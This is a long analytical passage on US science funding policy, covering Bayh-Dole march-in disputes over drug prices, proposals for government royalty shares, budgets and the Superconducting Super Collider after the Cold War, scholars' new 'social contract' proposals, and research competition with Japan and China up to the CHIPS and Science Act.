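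When John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed several hundred academic biomedical researchers in 2005, they found less cause for worry. About 1 percent had been delayed more than a month by somebody else's patent, and none had abandoned a project. But most never checked whether a patent covered their work, and owners seldom sue academics. The researchers had more trouble getting materials from other laboratories. Patents on tools therefore do most harm when the owner also controls the material, as DuPont did with its mice. A university can prevent much of this harm by licensing tools to everyone, as Stanford did.

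### Drug prices and the right to march in

Critics also complain that the public pays twice, once for the research and again for a drug at a monopoly price. The prostate cancer drug Xtandi came partly from federally funded research at the University of California and could cost as much as $178,000 a year in the United States without insurance. Someone GAO interviewed said it sold for $30,000 to $57,000 in other rich countries. Petitioners asked the health and defence departments to march in and let another company make it, but both refused. The health department replied in 2023 that the drug was widely available and that marching in would take too long to lower the price before the patents expired, though the latter reason could be used to reject almost any petition if the procedure is slow enough.

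The legal dispute is over the Act's definition of practical use, which requires that an invention's benefits be "available to the public on reasonable terms". Petitioners say an unaffordable price is not a reasonable term. Bayh and Dole wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2002 that they had never intended the government to use the Act to set prices. The government has received about a dozen petitions since 1980 but has never marched in, so no court has settled the matter.

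In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the rules for the Act, published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price when deciding whether to march in. The draft did not define an unreasonable price, and none of its three hypothetical cases about developing drugs used price as a reason to march in. About 91 percent of the 51,762 public comments supported the draft, but all 52 from universities opposed it. As of December 2025 the institute had no timetable for finishing it. ITIF's *Federal Tech Transfer Law Pays Tremendous Dividends* (2025), from a think tank that supports the Act, recommends that Congress rule out price as a reason to march in.

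Universities argue that companies and investors will avoid their inventions if the government can intervene after the expensive work is done. *The Misuse of the Bayh-Dole Act and the Folly of Price Controls* attributes a collapse in NIH's research agreements and licences to a reasonable-pricing clause that NIH adopted in 1989 and its director, Harold Varmus, withdrew in 1995. This is some evidence that companies dislike open-ended conditions on price. But NIH used the clause mainly in agreements about work in its own laboratories, and comparing the years before and after cannot separate the clause's effect from other changes in the industry.

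Both sides of the march-in debate may be exaggerating what is at stake. In one academic study that GAO describes, 68 of the 883 drugs approved from 1985 to 2022 had at least one patent that acknowledged federal support, but only 18 of those had no other patents. The government cannot march in on a company's privately funded patents, so a competitor might still be unable to sell a copy of the other 50. Marching in could help patients who need one of the 18, but it would do little to lower drug prices in general.

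### The government asks for a share

In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government should take half the profit from university patents that came out of federally funded research. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he said the money would pay for social security and complained that the government gave away $200 billion to $300 billion a year in grants.

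Lutnick's numbers are far too large to use here. GAO puts federal spending on basic and applied research at about $102 billion in fiscal 2023, of which about $42 billion went to universities and colleges. American universities together earn only a few billion dollars a year from licences, so half of that income would cover roughly a thousandth of the $2 trillion deficit he mentioned. Stephen Ezell of ITIF calculated that the government already collects 20 times as much in taxes from university research parks.

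A royalty share could be fair even if it raised little money. The lawyers Chan and Tierney (2026) suggest in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* that universities might gain stronger enforcement of their patents if the government had a stake in them. But the government's share would reduce the money that universities must already spend on research and education after paying inventors and costs.

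The Commerce Department has started to act on the idea. After Lutnick's interview, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced funding under which recipients may have to pay royalties or share revenue with the department. In August 2025 Lutnick had written to Harvard, threatening to take over its patents or license them to others. He accused the university of reporting inventions late, neglecting American manufacturers and failing to put inventions to use. The administration had already cancelled Harvard's federal grants, which a court later restored. Lutnick was using march-in rights to put pressure on a university, whereas for decades the argument over them had been about patients and drug prices. The law firm Jones Day, in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), advised clients that the administration seemed willing to use the threat as leverage. In February 2026 GAO reported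 that no agency had ever marched in.

Woodson, who teaches technology policy at Stony Brook University, argued in September 2026 that the Act no longer suits a government that intervenes openly in industry and buys shares in companies. He wants profit-sharing in three stages. Suppose a company builds on $4 million of federal research, spends $30 million of its own money and must repay twice the federal sum. It would owe nothing until it recovered its $30 million. It would then pay, say, 10 percent of its profits until it had repaid $8 million, which would take another $80 million of profit. If its revenue passed a threshold such as $500 million a year, it would pay 20 percent of its profits until the initial patents expired. The money would go into a fund for science or for taxpayers.

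Charging nothing at first would protect young companies better than Lutnick's flat half, because a university can collect royalties long before a company makes a profit. Deciding which profits come from federal research is a harder problem. In another study that GAO describes, 50 of 63 drug products had both federally supported patents and other patents. Woodson would have bodies such as technology transfer offices check companies' costs, and these bodies would face accounting disputes like those between Stanford and the Navy over overhead. A small royalty on sales, like Stanford's on the Cohen-Boyer patents, would be easier to check.

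Congress considered something similar before it passed the Act. The Senate's version required universities to repay some of the money from very profitable inventions, but the final law did not. The Coalition says agencies had "correctly concluded" that such payments would deter companies from taking licences. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, its director, Joseph Allen (2026), also rejects proposals to manage federal research like a government venture fund, an approach that Woodson notes is common abroad.

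Some agencies can avoid the Act by using "other transaction agreements", to which it does not apply. Whoever signs one gets only the patent rights they negotiate. NASA has been able to use these agreements since 1958, and Congress has gradually allowed more agencies to do so. Woodson reports that some agencies are using them more often.

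## The search for a new rationale after the Cold War, 1989 to 1998

The Bayh-Dole Act gave universities commercial results to show for federal money, but most research never leads to a licence. Rivalry with the Soviet Union had been a broader reason to fund research. While Americans feared falling behind, scientists seldom had to prove that a particular project would benefit anyone. Pielke and Byerly wrote that the end of the Cold War replaced "an overarching justification for research with a question mark". After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, scientists needed another argument for funding.

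If fear of the Soviet Union was what persuaded Congress to pay, research budgets should have fallen once the fear was gone.

### Research budgets after 1989

Federal budget authority for military research and development fell from $49.0 billion in 1989 to $38.5 billion in 1998, in 1996 dollars, while civilian research and development rose from $25.9 billion to $32.6 billion (Science & Engineering Indicators, *Federal R&D budget authority, by budget function*, 2004). But the military figure had peaked in 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell, so the end of the Cold War cannot explain why the decline began.

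Basic research did much better. The figures below come from *Federal obligations for basic research, by agency*, converted to billions of 1996 dollars.

| Agency | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health and Human Services (mostly the National Institutes of Health) | 5.29 | 6.06 | 6.72 |
| NASA | 1.71 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| National Science Foundation | 1.88 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| Energy | 1.70 | 1.87 | 1.93 |
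| Defense | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| All agencies | 12.78 | 14.26 | 14.66 |

Congress was willing to pay for basic research without a Soviet threat. Federal basic research as a whole grew by 15 percent over these eight years, and the Congressional Research Service (1998) called its steady growth a major feature of the past 50 years. The Defense Department's basic research fell by 12 percent, but it had made up only 9 percent of the federal total at the start. Nearly all of the $10 billion military cut came out of applied research and weapons development.

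The National Research Council's *Trends in Federal Support of Research and Graduate Education* (2001) reports that federal spending on research and development fell by 9.2 percent after inflation between 1992 and 1996. The Council attributes the drop to both the end of the Cold War and pressure to eliminate the budget deficit. Because the two coincided, the totals don't show how much each contributed. Between 1993 and 1997, 12 fields of research lost federal money and 10 gained. Physics, geology, and electrical and mechanical engineering did badly, but support for computer science rose by 39 percent, even though the field depended heavily on the Defense Department, whose research budget was falling. The National Science Foundation tended to raise or cut a field's funding when other agencies did, so it did not fill the gaps.

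President Clinton wanted to move money from military to civilian research, reversing the priority of the two previous administrations, according to Knezo's *Federal Research and Development* (2001). In *Public Support of Science* (1994), Schmitt, a former research head at General Electric who chaired the board of the American Institute of Physics, worried that much of the money would never reach civilian research. He was right to worry, because from 1993 to 1998 spending on military research and development fell by $5.4 billion in 1996 dollars, while civilian spending rose by only $2.2 billion.

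### The Superconducting Super Collider

The best-known project cancelled in these years was the Superconducting Super Collider, a proton accelerator that physicists planned to build in an 87-kilometre ring under Waxahachie, Texas. They hoped to use it to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. The protons would have collided at 40 TeV (trillion electronvolts), more than 20 times the energy of the machine at Fermilab in Illinois.

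President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. The physicist and historian Riordan (2016) writes in *A bridge too far* that Reagan's administration was deliberately trying to re-establish American leadership in particle physics, which was passing to CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. The United States was therefore competing with its allies rather than with the Soviet Union. In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to proceed with construction.

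The estimates then climbed. The first four figures come from the Los Angeles Times (1991) and the last from GAO's *Federal Research* (1993).

| Date | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1987 | $4.4 billion | Energy Department |
| By 1989 | $5.9 billion | Energy Department, after adjusting for inflation |
| Autumn 1990 | $11.8 billion | One internal Energy Department estimate |
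| February 1991 | $8.2 billion | Energy Department |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | GAO |

Some of the increase came from the physics requirements. In late 1989 the designers found they needed roughly $2 billion more to be confident of reaching the intended collision rate, partly for magnets with a wider opening for the beam. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, suggested saving hundreds of millions of dollars by reducing the energy to 35 TeV. Most of his colleagues refused because they wanted to be sure of finding the Higgs boson or whatever took its place. A weaker machine would also have given Congress reason to ask why Americans did not join the cheaper collider that CERN was planning.

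Riordan and his co-authors estimate that choosing a new site in Texas added about another $2 billion to the cost, because Fermilab already had much of the equipment and many of the people. Congress also raised the cost by providing the money slowly. GAO calculated that limits on annual funding would add between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion.

In February 1993 GAO reported that the collider's managers still had no complete system for tracking costs, and that engineering services and conventional construction were on course to cost $630 million more than the planned $1.26 billion. John Dingell, who had earlier investigated Stanford's accounts, held a hearing in June and called the collider one of the worst cases of contract mismanagement his subcommittee had seen.

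Physicists were divided too. Philip Anderson of Princeton, Theodore Geballe of Stanford and Rustum Roy criticised the project publicly, and some physicists feared it would take money from other branches of physics. Leon Lederman, a Nobel laureate and former director of Fermilab, was one of its leading advocates. Few people in Congress said the science was bad. Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, called it "good science" but "not affordable science".

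Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology* had put the project at 20 percent complete that summer.

### How much the end of the Cold War mattered

*Looking Back* (1993), an appraisal that the American Institute of Physics published within days of the Superconducting Super Collider's cancellation, lists nine reasons for the decision, including cost, the deficit, bad bookkeeping and new members of Congress who had promised to cut spending. Of the 113 first-term representatives who voted, 81 opposed the collider. The list omits the Cold War, but speakers on a panel in 2001 gave it more weight. Raddick, who reported the discussion for the American Physical Society, writes that Congress no longer funded basic research to compete with the Soviet Union, so physicists needed other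 justifications. Thomas Kirk, who had helped to close the laboratory, pointed out that other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still received the money to finish.

The loss of the Soviet rival mattered mainly because it removed a fallback argument. GAO told Congress in May 1993 that the Super Collider was not expected to directly benefit national security. Robert Wilson had admitted much the same about Fermilab in the 1960s, and Congress had funded it anyway. But Fermilab had cost far less, so the comparison does not show that the Super Collider would have survived in a longer Cold War.

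The end of the Cold War also affected the collider more directly. The project badly needed foreign money to reassure the House, and in early 1993 the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, drafted a letter for Clinton asking Japan for $1 billion. Memos that became public in 2014 show the National Security Council objected strongly. It did not want Japan to think the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese help in other areas, such as aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter.

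The space station had lost the same rival and had many of the same problems, but Congress kept it that same year. The American Institute of Physics attributed this to the station having more jobs, spread over more of the country. Schmitt stressed the declining influence of Texas, which had recently lost a Speaker of the House, a president and the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee.

The Energy Department's spending on basic research was also higher in 1997 than in 1993, so Congress had not turned against physics that lacked a military use. Cost and management better explain why this project failed when most basic research did not, though the end of the Cold War probably removed protection that a badly run project would have needed. Riordan thinks a cheaper machine at Fermilab would have survived. CERN's Large Hadron Collider survived a cost increase from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3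 billion Swiss francs, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. More than 20 nations had committed money before construction, CERN's council did not put the project through annual votes, and an experienced accelerator physicist ran it.

American physicists lost some of their autonomy well before Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider. In 1990 the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, put an engineer, Edward Siskin, into the project's management to take control away from them. Physicists had been free to manage their earlier work partly because they had asked for less money.

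### Mikulski's terms

Two Democrats with influence over research budgets tried to set clearer terms for funding science. George Brown, the chairman of the House science committee, objected that scientists took credit for social progress although the path from discovery to benefit was "neither certain nor straight". He wanted to tell researchers which goals mattered and let them choose the experiments. An agricultural scientist, for example, would be given the goal of feeding more people without exhausting the soil, but would still decide which crops to test.

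Barbara Mikulski of Maryland chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled the National Science Foundation's budget. AIP's *The Other Shoe Drops* (1993) recounts that in September 1993 her committee's report on the annual spending bill stated that "not less than 60 percent" of the Foundation's yearly research should be "strategic". By strategic research she meant research, basic or not, that serves a national goal. She warned scientists not to relabel curiosity-driven work as strategic, and said that if the Foundation could not set "specific performance milestones", some of its money should go to agencies that could.

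In return, the committee recommended a 9 percent increase for the Foundation, although AIP noted that the total for all the agencies under the subcommittee had grown by only about 2 percent. This came closer to a real bargain than any other proposal of the period, because Mikulski could deliver the money and threaten to take it away. Her terms were not legally binding, but Physics Today explained that officials ignored an appropriations report "at their peril".

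The Foundation got its 9 percent. Its new director, Neal Lane, was noncommittal at first, according to the newsletter of the Consortium of Social Science Associations (archived in COSSA, 2016). But in March 1994 Mikulski was enthusiastic about the agency's response, according to AIP's *NSF Clears an Important Hurdle in the FY 1995 Appropriations Cycle* (1994). Six months is very little time to redirect research, since many grants run for several years, so she must have been responding mostly to plans and descriptions.

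Scientists could meet Senator Mikulski's 60 percent target for strategic research by describing the same work differently, as they could with the Mansfield Amendment's test of military relevance. The National Science Foundation's funding for basic research grew by about 9 percent after inflation between 1993 and 1997, but this does not show whether her target had any effect, because strategic research can also be basic.

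Congress made a more general demand in the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which required federal programmes to measure their performance against stated goals. The performance of research was hard to measure well. Richard Zare chaired a National Research Council committee on the problem, and Pielke and Byerly quote him as describing a "large chasm" between asking for such measures and getting reliable ones.

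### Successors to the Bush report

The Clinton administration published *Science in the National Interest* in August 1994. It promised to keep the United States among the leaders in all the main fields of science and to connect basic research more closely with goals such as health, prosperity and environmental protection. It also rejected the linear model, comparing research to an ecosystem in which basic science, applied science and technology depend on each other. It suggested a long-term goal of spending about 3 percent of gross domestic product on research and development, counting all sources of funding. The administration did not say what would happen if scientists did not produce the expected benefits or the government did not provide the money.

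Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, and the House science committee later asked Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican and former physics professor, to lead a study of science policy. *Unlocking Our Future*, which the committee released in September 1998, was meant to update Bush's report for a world of economic competition. Ehlers kept Bush's central claim that the government should pay for basic research because companies will not pay for enough of it. He emphasized the later stages of development more than Bush had, and warned of a "valley of death" between federally funded discoveries and the products that companies are ready to develop. He also wanted better science education and more use of science in public decisions. Most of these proposals added tasks to the old arrangement without changing its basic exchange.

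In October 1998 the Senate passed a bill that set a goal of doubling federal spending on civilian research over about 12 years, which requires growth of roughly 6 percent a year. Its sponsors included Phil Gramm of Texas, who had fought for the Super Collider, and Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut. The House did not act on it. If it had become law, later Congresses would have had to appropriate the money every year.

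### The scholars' contracts

Academics also proposed new terms for the contract, but some described what was wrong better than they explained what each side should do about it.

| Proposal | What scientists would give | What scientists would get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guston and Keniston, 1994 | Honest work and a steady flow of useful discoveries | Money for the basic research that reviewers judge best |
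| Byerly and Pielke, 1995 and 1998 | Evidence that their research meets national needs | Continued support and a part in setting the terms |
| Stokes, 1997 | More basic research on problems that matter to society | Room to pursue understanding within those problems |
| Lubchenco, 1997 | Work on society's most urgent needs, and wide sharing of the results | Public funding, at no stated level |

David Guston and the social psychologist Kenneth Keniston were mainly describing the existing bargain, which they called fragile. In a passage quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, they wrote that the Soviet threat had been replaced as a rationale by the claim that innovation based on science was the essential ingredient of an "elixir" for the economy. Schmitt raised the obvious difficulty that Americans had been winning most of the Nobel prizes while many American industries lost ground to foreign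 competitors.

Byerly and Pielke asked for the largest change. They thought scientists started with research and tried to prove it useful, when they should start with national needs and ask what research would help meet them. In their example of climate change, the government under the old contract funds climate models in the hope that better predictions will lead to better policy. Under the new contract, predictions would mainly draw attention to the problem, and other researchers would help design policies and check whether they worked. Byerly and Pielke also wanted data on how research produces benefits, and they asked which important problems science could do little about. Some scientists could lose their grants if that question were answered honestly. But Byerly and Pielke did not specify how science would meet national needs under the new contract, which their table lists as "to be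 determined".

Donald Stokes, a political scientist at Princeton, thought Bush was wrong to place basic and applied research at opposite ends of a line. He asked separately whether a researcher is seeking basic understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he worked out the structure of the atom, while Thomas Edison mainly sought a use when he developed electric light. Louis Pasteur sought both when he studied fermentation and disease, and Stokes called this "use-inspired basic research". Schmitt had made a similar case in 1994, using the example of Oswald Avery, who was working on pneumonia when he and his colleagues found that DNA carries hereditary information.

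Stokes's scheme shows why Mikulski's demand need not have been an attack on basic science. He wrote that politicians heard scientists' requests for money as claims to an entitlement, while scientists heard "strategic research" as a call for purely applied work. The scheme is less useful for dividing a budget, because it does not show how much an agency should spend on pure basic research and how much on use-inspired basic research. Pielke and Byerly objected that it did not lead to specific policy steps. Famous examples also favour the scheme, since use-inspired research that produced neither understanding nor a use tends to be forgotten.

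Jane Lubchenco, a marine ecologist, proposed her version of a new social contract in February 1997 as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. She argued that people were now changing the climate, the oceans and biodiversity so much that scientists had to change what they worked on. They should address the most urgent problems in proportion to their importance and share what they learned widely. The audience gave her a standing ovation. She expected more of scientists than Bush had, but she left them to decide which needs were urgent. A member of Congress who ranked jobs or crime above ecology would have had no obvious way to object.

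By 2007 the science policy scholar Elizabeth McNie had counted nearly a dozen proposals for a new contract, including one that Michael Gibbons made in 1999. She observed that all of them came from the scientific side, which is a serious objection to calling them contracts. The objection needs some qualification, because Byerly had been chief of staff of the House science committee, and Brown had asked scientists for a new contract in 1992. Politicians also had less need to speak of a contract, since Mikulski could set conditions through a spending bill, while Lubchenco could only make a promise and hope that the government would accept it.

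### Where the money went

In 1998 the federal deficit turned into a surplus and research budgets recovered. By 1999, according to the National Research Council, federal spending on research was 11.7 percent higher than in 1993 after inflation. Excluding the National Institutes of Health (NIH), it was only 1.4 percent higher. The National Academies reported that NIH's share of federal research funding grew from 32.1 to 38.4 percent over the same six years.

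Congress then doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. The campaign for the increase had support from both parties, and from patients' groups and universities in almost every state. Under the budget proposed for 2003, health would have accounted for all of the inflation-adjusted growth in civilian research and development since 1998. That slightly exaggerates the imbalance between health and other fields, because NASA moved the space station out of the count in 2000. But Government Executive's *The Science Deficit* (2005) also reports that federal support for engineering and the physical and environmental sciences had shrunk.

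None of the new contracts explains this result very well. Lubchenco's priority, the environment, did not win. Pielke and Byerly could point out that Congress had started from a national need, but it had not first asked for evidence that doubling the budget would meet that need. NIH promised to cure diseases that voters feared, the kind of promise politicians had always found easiest to accept. Harold Varmus, who had directed NIH during the first part of the doubling, warned in 2000 that medicine also depended on physics, chemistry and engineering, so neglecting them would eventually slow medical research.

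By 2002 Mikulski had joined the effort to double the National Science Foundation's budget, as Congress was doing with NIH's. AIP's *Senate Appropriators Criticize NSF Budget Request* (2002) describes her and her Republican counterpart, Christopher Bond, promising the doubling and complaining that the administration had asked for a real increase of only 3 percent. Congress authorised the doubling that December but never appropriated the money.

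## Competition with Japan and China as a reason to fund science

Supporters of research funding could point to Japan as a second rival while the Soviet Union still existed. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips and were gaining on them in cars. A presidential commission led by John Young of Hewlett-Packard warned in 1985 that the United States was losing its ability to compete, and called for more research, among other remedies. In 1987 the Reagan administration proposed doubling the National Science Foundation's budget over five years, and Congress authorised large increases the next year. The Defense Department also began paying about $100 million a year towards Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers that worked on manufacturing methods.

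Japan was an awkward example for defenders of basic research, because its companies had caught up mainly by manufacturing well and using science that others had published. American chip makers recovered in the 1990s, partly by improving their factories and partly by concentrating on microprocessors. It is still unclear how much Sematech helped. Japan's economy stagnated after 1990, even though the country kept spending close to 3 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on research.

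Later advocates made much the same argument about China. It has four premises:

- Research raises a nation's productivity and security.
- Enough of the gain stays at home.
- A rival's lead does harm.
- More public money for research is an effective answer.

If research more than pays for itself at home, a country should fund it whether or not it has a rival. Rivalry adds to the case only if it makes funding more urgent or some fields more important than others.

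### What public research returns

The return on public research is hard to measure because governments do not change research budgets at random. If Congress spends more when the economy is doing well, research will look more productive than it is. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to avoid this problem by reading budgets, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress had changed the research budgets of five large agencies between 1947 and 2019. They found 257 significant changes and excluded 46 that responded to the short-run state of the economy, such as stimulus spending. They then tracked the total factor productivity of American businesses (the output they get from a given amount of labour and capital) for 15 years after each of the other changes.

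An increase in non-defence funding that raised the government's stock of research capital by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. Productivity changed little for several years but was clearly higher after 8 to 15 years. Some of the gain came from schools, roads and other public works that states and cities built over the same years. After removing this part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* put it at 150 to 300 percent.

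Their own figures allow a rough check. Non-defence research capital has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, and they estimate that a 1 percent increase in it raises output by about 0.06 percent. For every $100 of GDP, that increase is 3.9 cents of research capital, and it adds about 6 cents of output a year. Each extra dollar of research capital therefore adds roughly $1.54 of output a year.

This strongly supports the claim about productivity, with some reservations. Their 74 years of data contain only about five separate 15-year periods, so a few large episodes could heavily influence the result. NASA received most of the extra money in their non-defence cases, and plant genetics might return more or less per dollar than rockets. For defence research they found little sign of a lasting gain in productivity, though they mention a study of several rich countries by Moretti and colleagues that did.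 They suggest that secrecy may keep military results from spreading, or that the gains take longer than 15 years. Productivity is also the wrong measure of security, since a radar that deters an attack is useful even if no business ever uses it.

### Who gets the gains

Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the productivity of American businesses, so the return they report is a gain to the United States. It does not include any benefit other countries got from the same research.

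In 1995 the economists David Coe and Elhanan Helpman estimated how much of the benefit of a country's research goes to other countries. Using data on 22 countries from 1971 to 1990, they compared each country's productivity with its own stock of business research and with a stock of foreign research, weighted by how much it imported from each country. About a quarter of the benefit of research in the seven largest economies appeared to go to their trading partners, and small countries that traded heavily gained the most from research abroad. Wolfgang Keller later repeated the analysis with trading partners assigned at random and got similar results. This casts doubt on whether knowledge spreads through trade, though countries may still benefit from each other's research in other ways.

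The premise holds if about three-quarters of the gain stays in the country that does the research. But Coe and Helpman studied business research, and more of the gain from basic research probably goes abroad because scientists publish it. This also makes a lead harder to keep, since rivals benefit from American research. Americans benefit from Chinese research in the same way.

Some of the gain stays in the United States because many of the foreign students trained there stay. About three-quarters of those who earn American doctorates in science and engineering on temporary visas are still in the country five years later, and about two-thirds are after ten, according to the *Executive Summary* of the 2026 indicators from NCSES, the federal statistical office for science.

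A gain for the country may not reach many of the taxpayers who paid for it. In *Unknown Knowns* (2020), Sarewitz wrote that the United States led the world in science by almost any measure, but the widely shared benefits this lead was supposed to bring seemed to be moving further out of reach. His main example was biomedical research, the country's strongest field, which had not protected the public from COVID-19. He blamed the government's habit of funding research when it needed to reform health care or help create jobs. An average return of 140 percent is compatible with his complaint, because an average does not show who received the money.

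### Whether a rival's lead does harm

The economist Paul Krugman argued in 1994 that countries do not compete the way companies do. If Pepsi does well, Coca-Cola usually loses sales, but a richer Japan buys more American goods and sells Americans better ones. In this view, a country's living standards depend mostly on its own productivity. Ten years later, Paul Samuelson in effect replied with an example in which China becomes better at making something the United States used to export. American export prices fall, and Americans can end up permanently worse off even though the world as a whole is richer. Samuelson showed that this can happen, but not how often.

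The case for harm is easier to make about security. Margonelli, in *What Lies Beyond the Politics of Pure Science?*, noticed that national security arguments had changed since the Cold War, when the people who made them wanted military superiority. By 2022, officials were also worried that a hostile government could interrupt the supply of chips, which cars, refrigerators and farm machinery all depend on.

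The harm from a rival's lead depends on the field. A Chinese laboratory that finds a better cancer drug helps any American who can buy it, but a Chinese lead in code-breaking has no such benefit for Americans. Competition with other countries therefore gives the government a reason to fund some fields heavily, but little reason to fund others, such as astronomy.

### From *Gathering Storm* to the CHIPS and Science Act

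In 2005 members of Congress from both parties asked the National Academies how the United States could stay competitive. A committee chaired by Norman Augustine, the former head of Lockheed Martin, answered within months in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*. The committee recommended raising federal spending on long-term basic research by 10 percent a year for seven years, nearly doubling it. It also recommended recruiting 10,000 new science and mathematics teachers a year, making visas easier for foreign scientists to get, and creating an energy agency modelled on the Defense Department's research agency.

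The report became famous partly for an alarming claim in its early version that China graduated 600,000 engineers a year and the United States 70,000. Researchers at Duke University found that the Chinese figure included people with two- or three-year qualifications. When they counted only bachelor's degrees and included computing in both countries, they got about 350,000 for China and 137,000 for the United States. China was still ahead, but it had more than four times the population. The Academies corrected the figures in the final version.

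Congress adopted much of the plan in the America COMPETES Act of 2007, including the energy agency, and renewed the law in 2010. In 2020, Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bolder proposal, the Endless Frontier Act. They borrowed Vannevar Bush's title but wanted the government to choose the research subjects, which Bush had opposed. The bill would have given a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation $100 billion over five years for ten named technologies, or about $20 billion a year, when the agency's whole annual budget was about $8 billion.

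Congress cut the proposal down and passed it as part of the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The act kept the technology directorate and authorised $16.3 billion for it over five years, out of $81 billion for the whole agency.

An authorisation sets out what Congress intends to spend, but the agency gets no money until Congress passes a separate appropriation. The table adds up the Foundation's yearly figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), with the final 2026 appropriation from the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The sums are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

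| Law | Fiscal years | Authorised | Appropriated | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation Act of 1988 | 1989–93 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 83% |
| Authorisation Act of 2002 | 2003–07 | 37.7 | 27.9 | 74% |
| COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010 | 2008–13 | 45.6 | 40.2 | 88% |
| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | 2023–26 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 58% |

The table leaves out two one-off supplements, $3.0 billion in 2009 and $1.0 billion in 2023. Including them would raise the COMPETES share to 95 percent and the CHIPS share to 59 percent.

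In 2024 the new technology directorate received $618 million, or 18 percent of its authorised $3.35 billion, an even smaller share than the agency as a whole received. By contrast, Congress appropriated about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry in the 2022 law itself, so companies did not have to wait for later Congresses to provide the money. In 2023 Congress and President Biden agreed to cap spending, and the Foundation's authorised increases had to compete with all other spending under the cap.

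After inflation, the Foundation's appropriation was only $195 million higher in 2025 than in 2003, and the 2026 appropriation is lower than the one for 2003. Congress has authorised $18.9 billion for 2027, but *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators proposed a modest increase and House appropriators backed a cut of 20 percent.

Congress has promised money for research in response to foreign rivalry more often than it has delivered it. It did fully fund the doubling of the National Institutes of Health budget, but the case for that increase rested mostly on the promise of cures. The National Science Foundation might have received even less without competition from China, but there is little evidence that rivalry alone can secure research funding.

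### How China and the United States compare

These figures are from NCSES.

| Measure | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development spending, 2024, adjusted for prices | $1.028 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| The same as a share of GDP | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Share of the world's research papers, 2024 | 31% | 12% |
| Doctorates in science and engineering | 53,000 (2022) | 45,000 (2023) |
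| Share of the world's venture capital, 2024 | 12% | 60% |
| Share of world output of knowledge-intensive services, 2024 | 11% | 43% |

Whether China spends more on research than the United States depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. OECD (2026) reports that China spent about 102 percent as much as the United States in 2024 after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, but only about 50 percent as much at market exchange rates. With an older price comparison, the adjusted figure is 90 to 95 percent. Adjusting for prices makes sense because a researcher's salary buys more in China, but the adjustment uses prices across the whole economy, not laboratory prices, and an imported microscope costs about the same in both countries. The two countries' spending is close, and it is not certain which is ahead.

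Research quality is also hard to compare. By 2022 China had more of the most-cited papers than any other country, according to The Week's *China surpasses US in research spending* (2026). NCSES finds that American papers are still more likely than average to be highly cited in several fields, including physics, computing and medicine. China can still lead in total because it publishes more than twice as many papers as the United States.

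China still spends a relatively small share of its R&D money on basic research. According to official figures in Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), spending on basic research grew by 13.3 percent that year but made up only about 7 percent of the total, compared with roughly 15 percent in the United States. China has therefore caught up mostly through applied research and development, as Japan did.

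Companies account for about 77 percent of research and development in both the United States and China, and they supplied nearly three-quarters of China's increase in 2025, which limits how much public money can change the totals. The American government committed $194 billion to research and development in 2024, including about $47 billion (24 percent) for basic research. Doubling the amount for basic research would raise the national total by less than 5 percent. The better argument for more public money is the long-run return that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, which includes a small increase in companies' own research.

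Public research budgets in the United States and China are moving in opposite directions. The American government's research budget fell by 7.8 percent after inflation in 2025, according to OECD data in IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *3,93 Billionen Yuan für Forschung* reports that China's public spending on science and technology rose by 4.4 percent.

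### New terms for scientists

When the government funds science to compete with a rival, scientists get the money on different terms, including a list of named technologies. The CHIPS and Science Act directs the National Science Foundation to concentrate its new directorate on "key technology focus areas" such as artificial intelligence, quantum information science and biotechnology, and the director must update the list every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* likewise justifies the Foundation's $8.8 billion by the need to stay at the forefront of quantum science, artificial intelligence and advanced manufacturing.

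Being on the list helps a field but does not guarantee its funding. When the Trump administration proposed cutting the Foundation by 57 percent for 2026, it asked for slightly more money for artificial intelligence and quantum science, but proposed cutting microelectronics by 54 percent and advanced manufacturing by 65 percent. Mathematics and the physical sciences would have lost 67 percent. Congress rejected most of these cuts, but the request shows that politicians can use the competitiveness argument to shrink research as well as to expand it. A geologist who studies ancient oceans has a weaker claim to funding under this argument than under Bush's, which treated all good basic research as a possible source of benefits.

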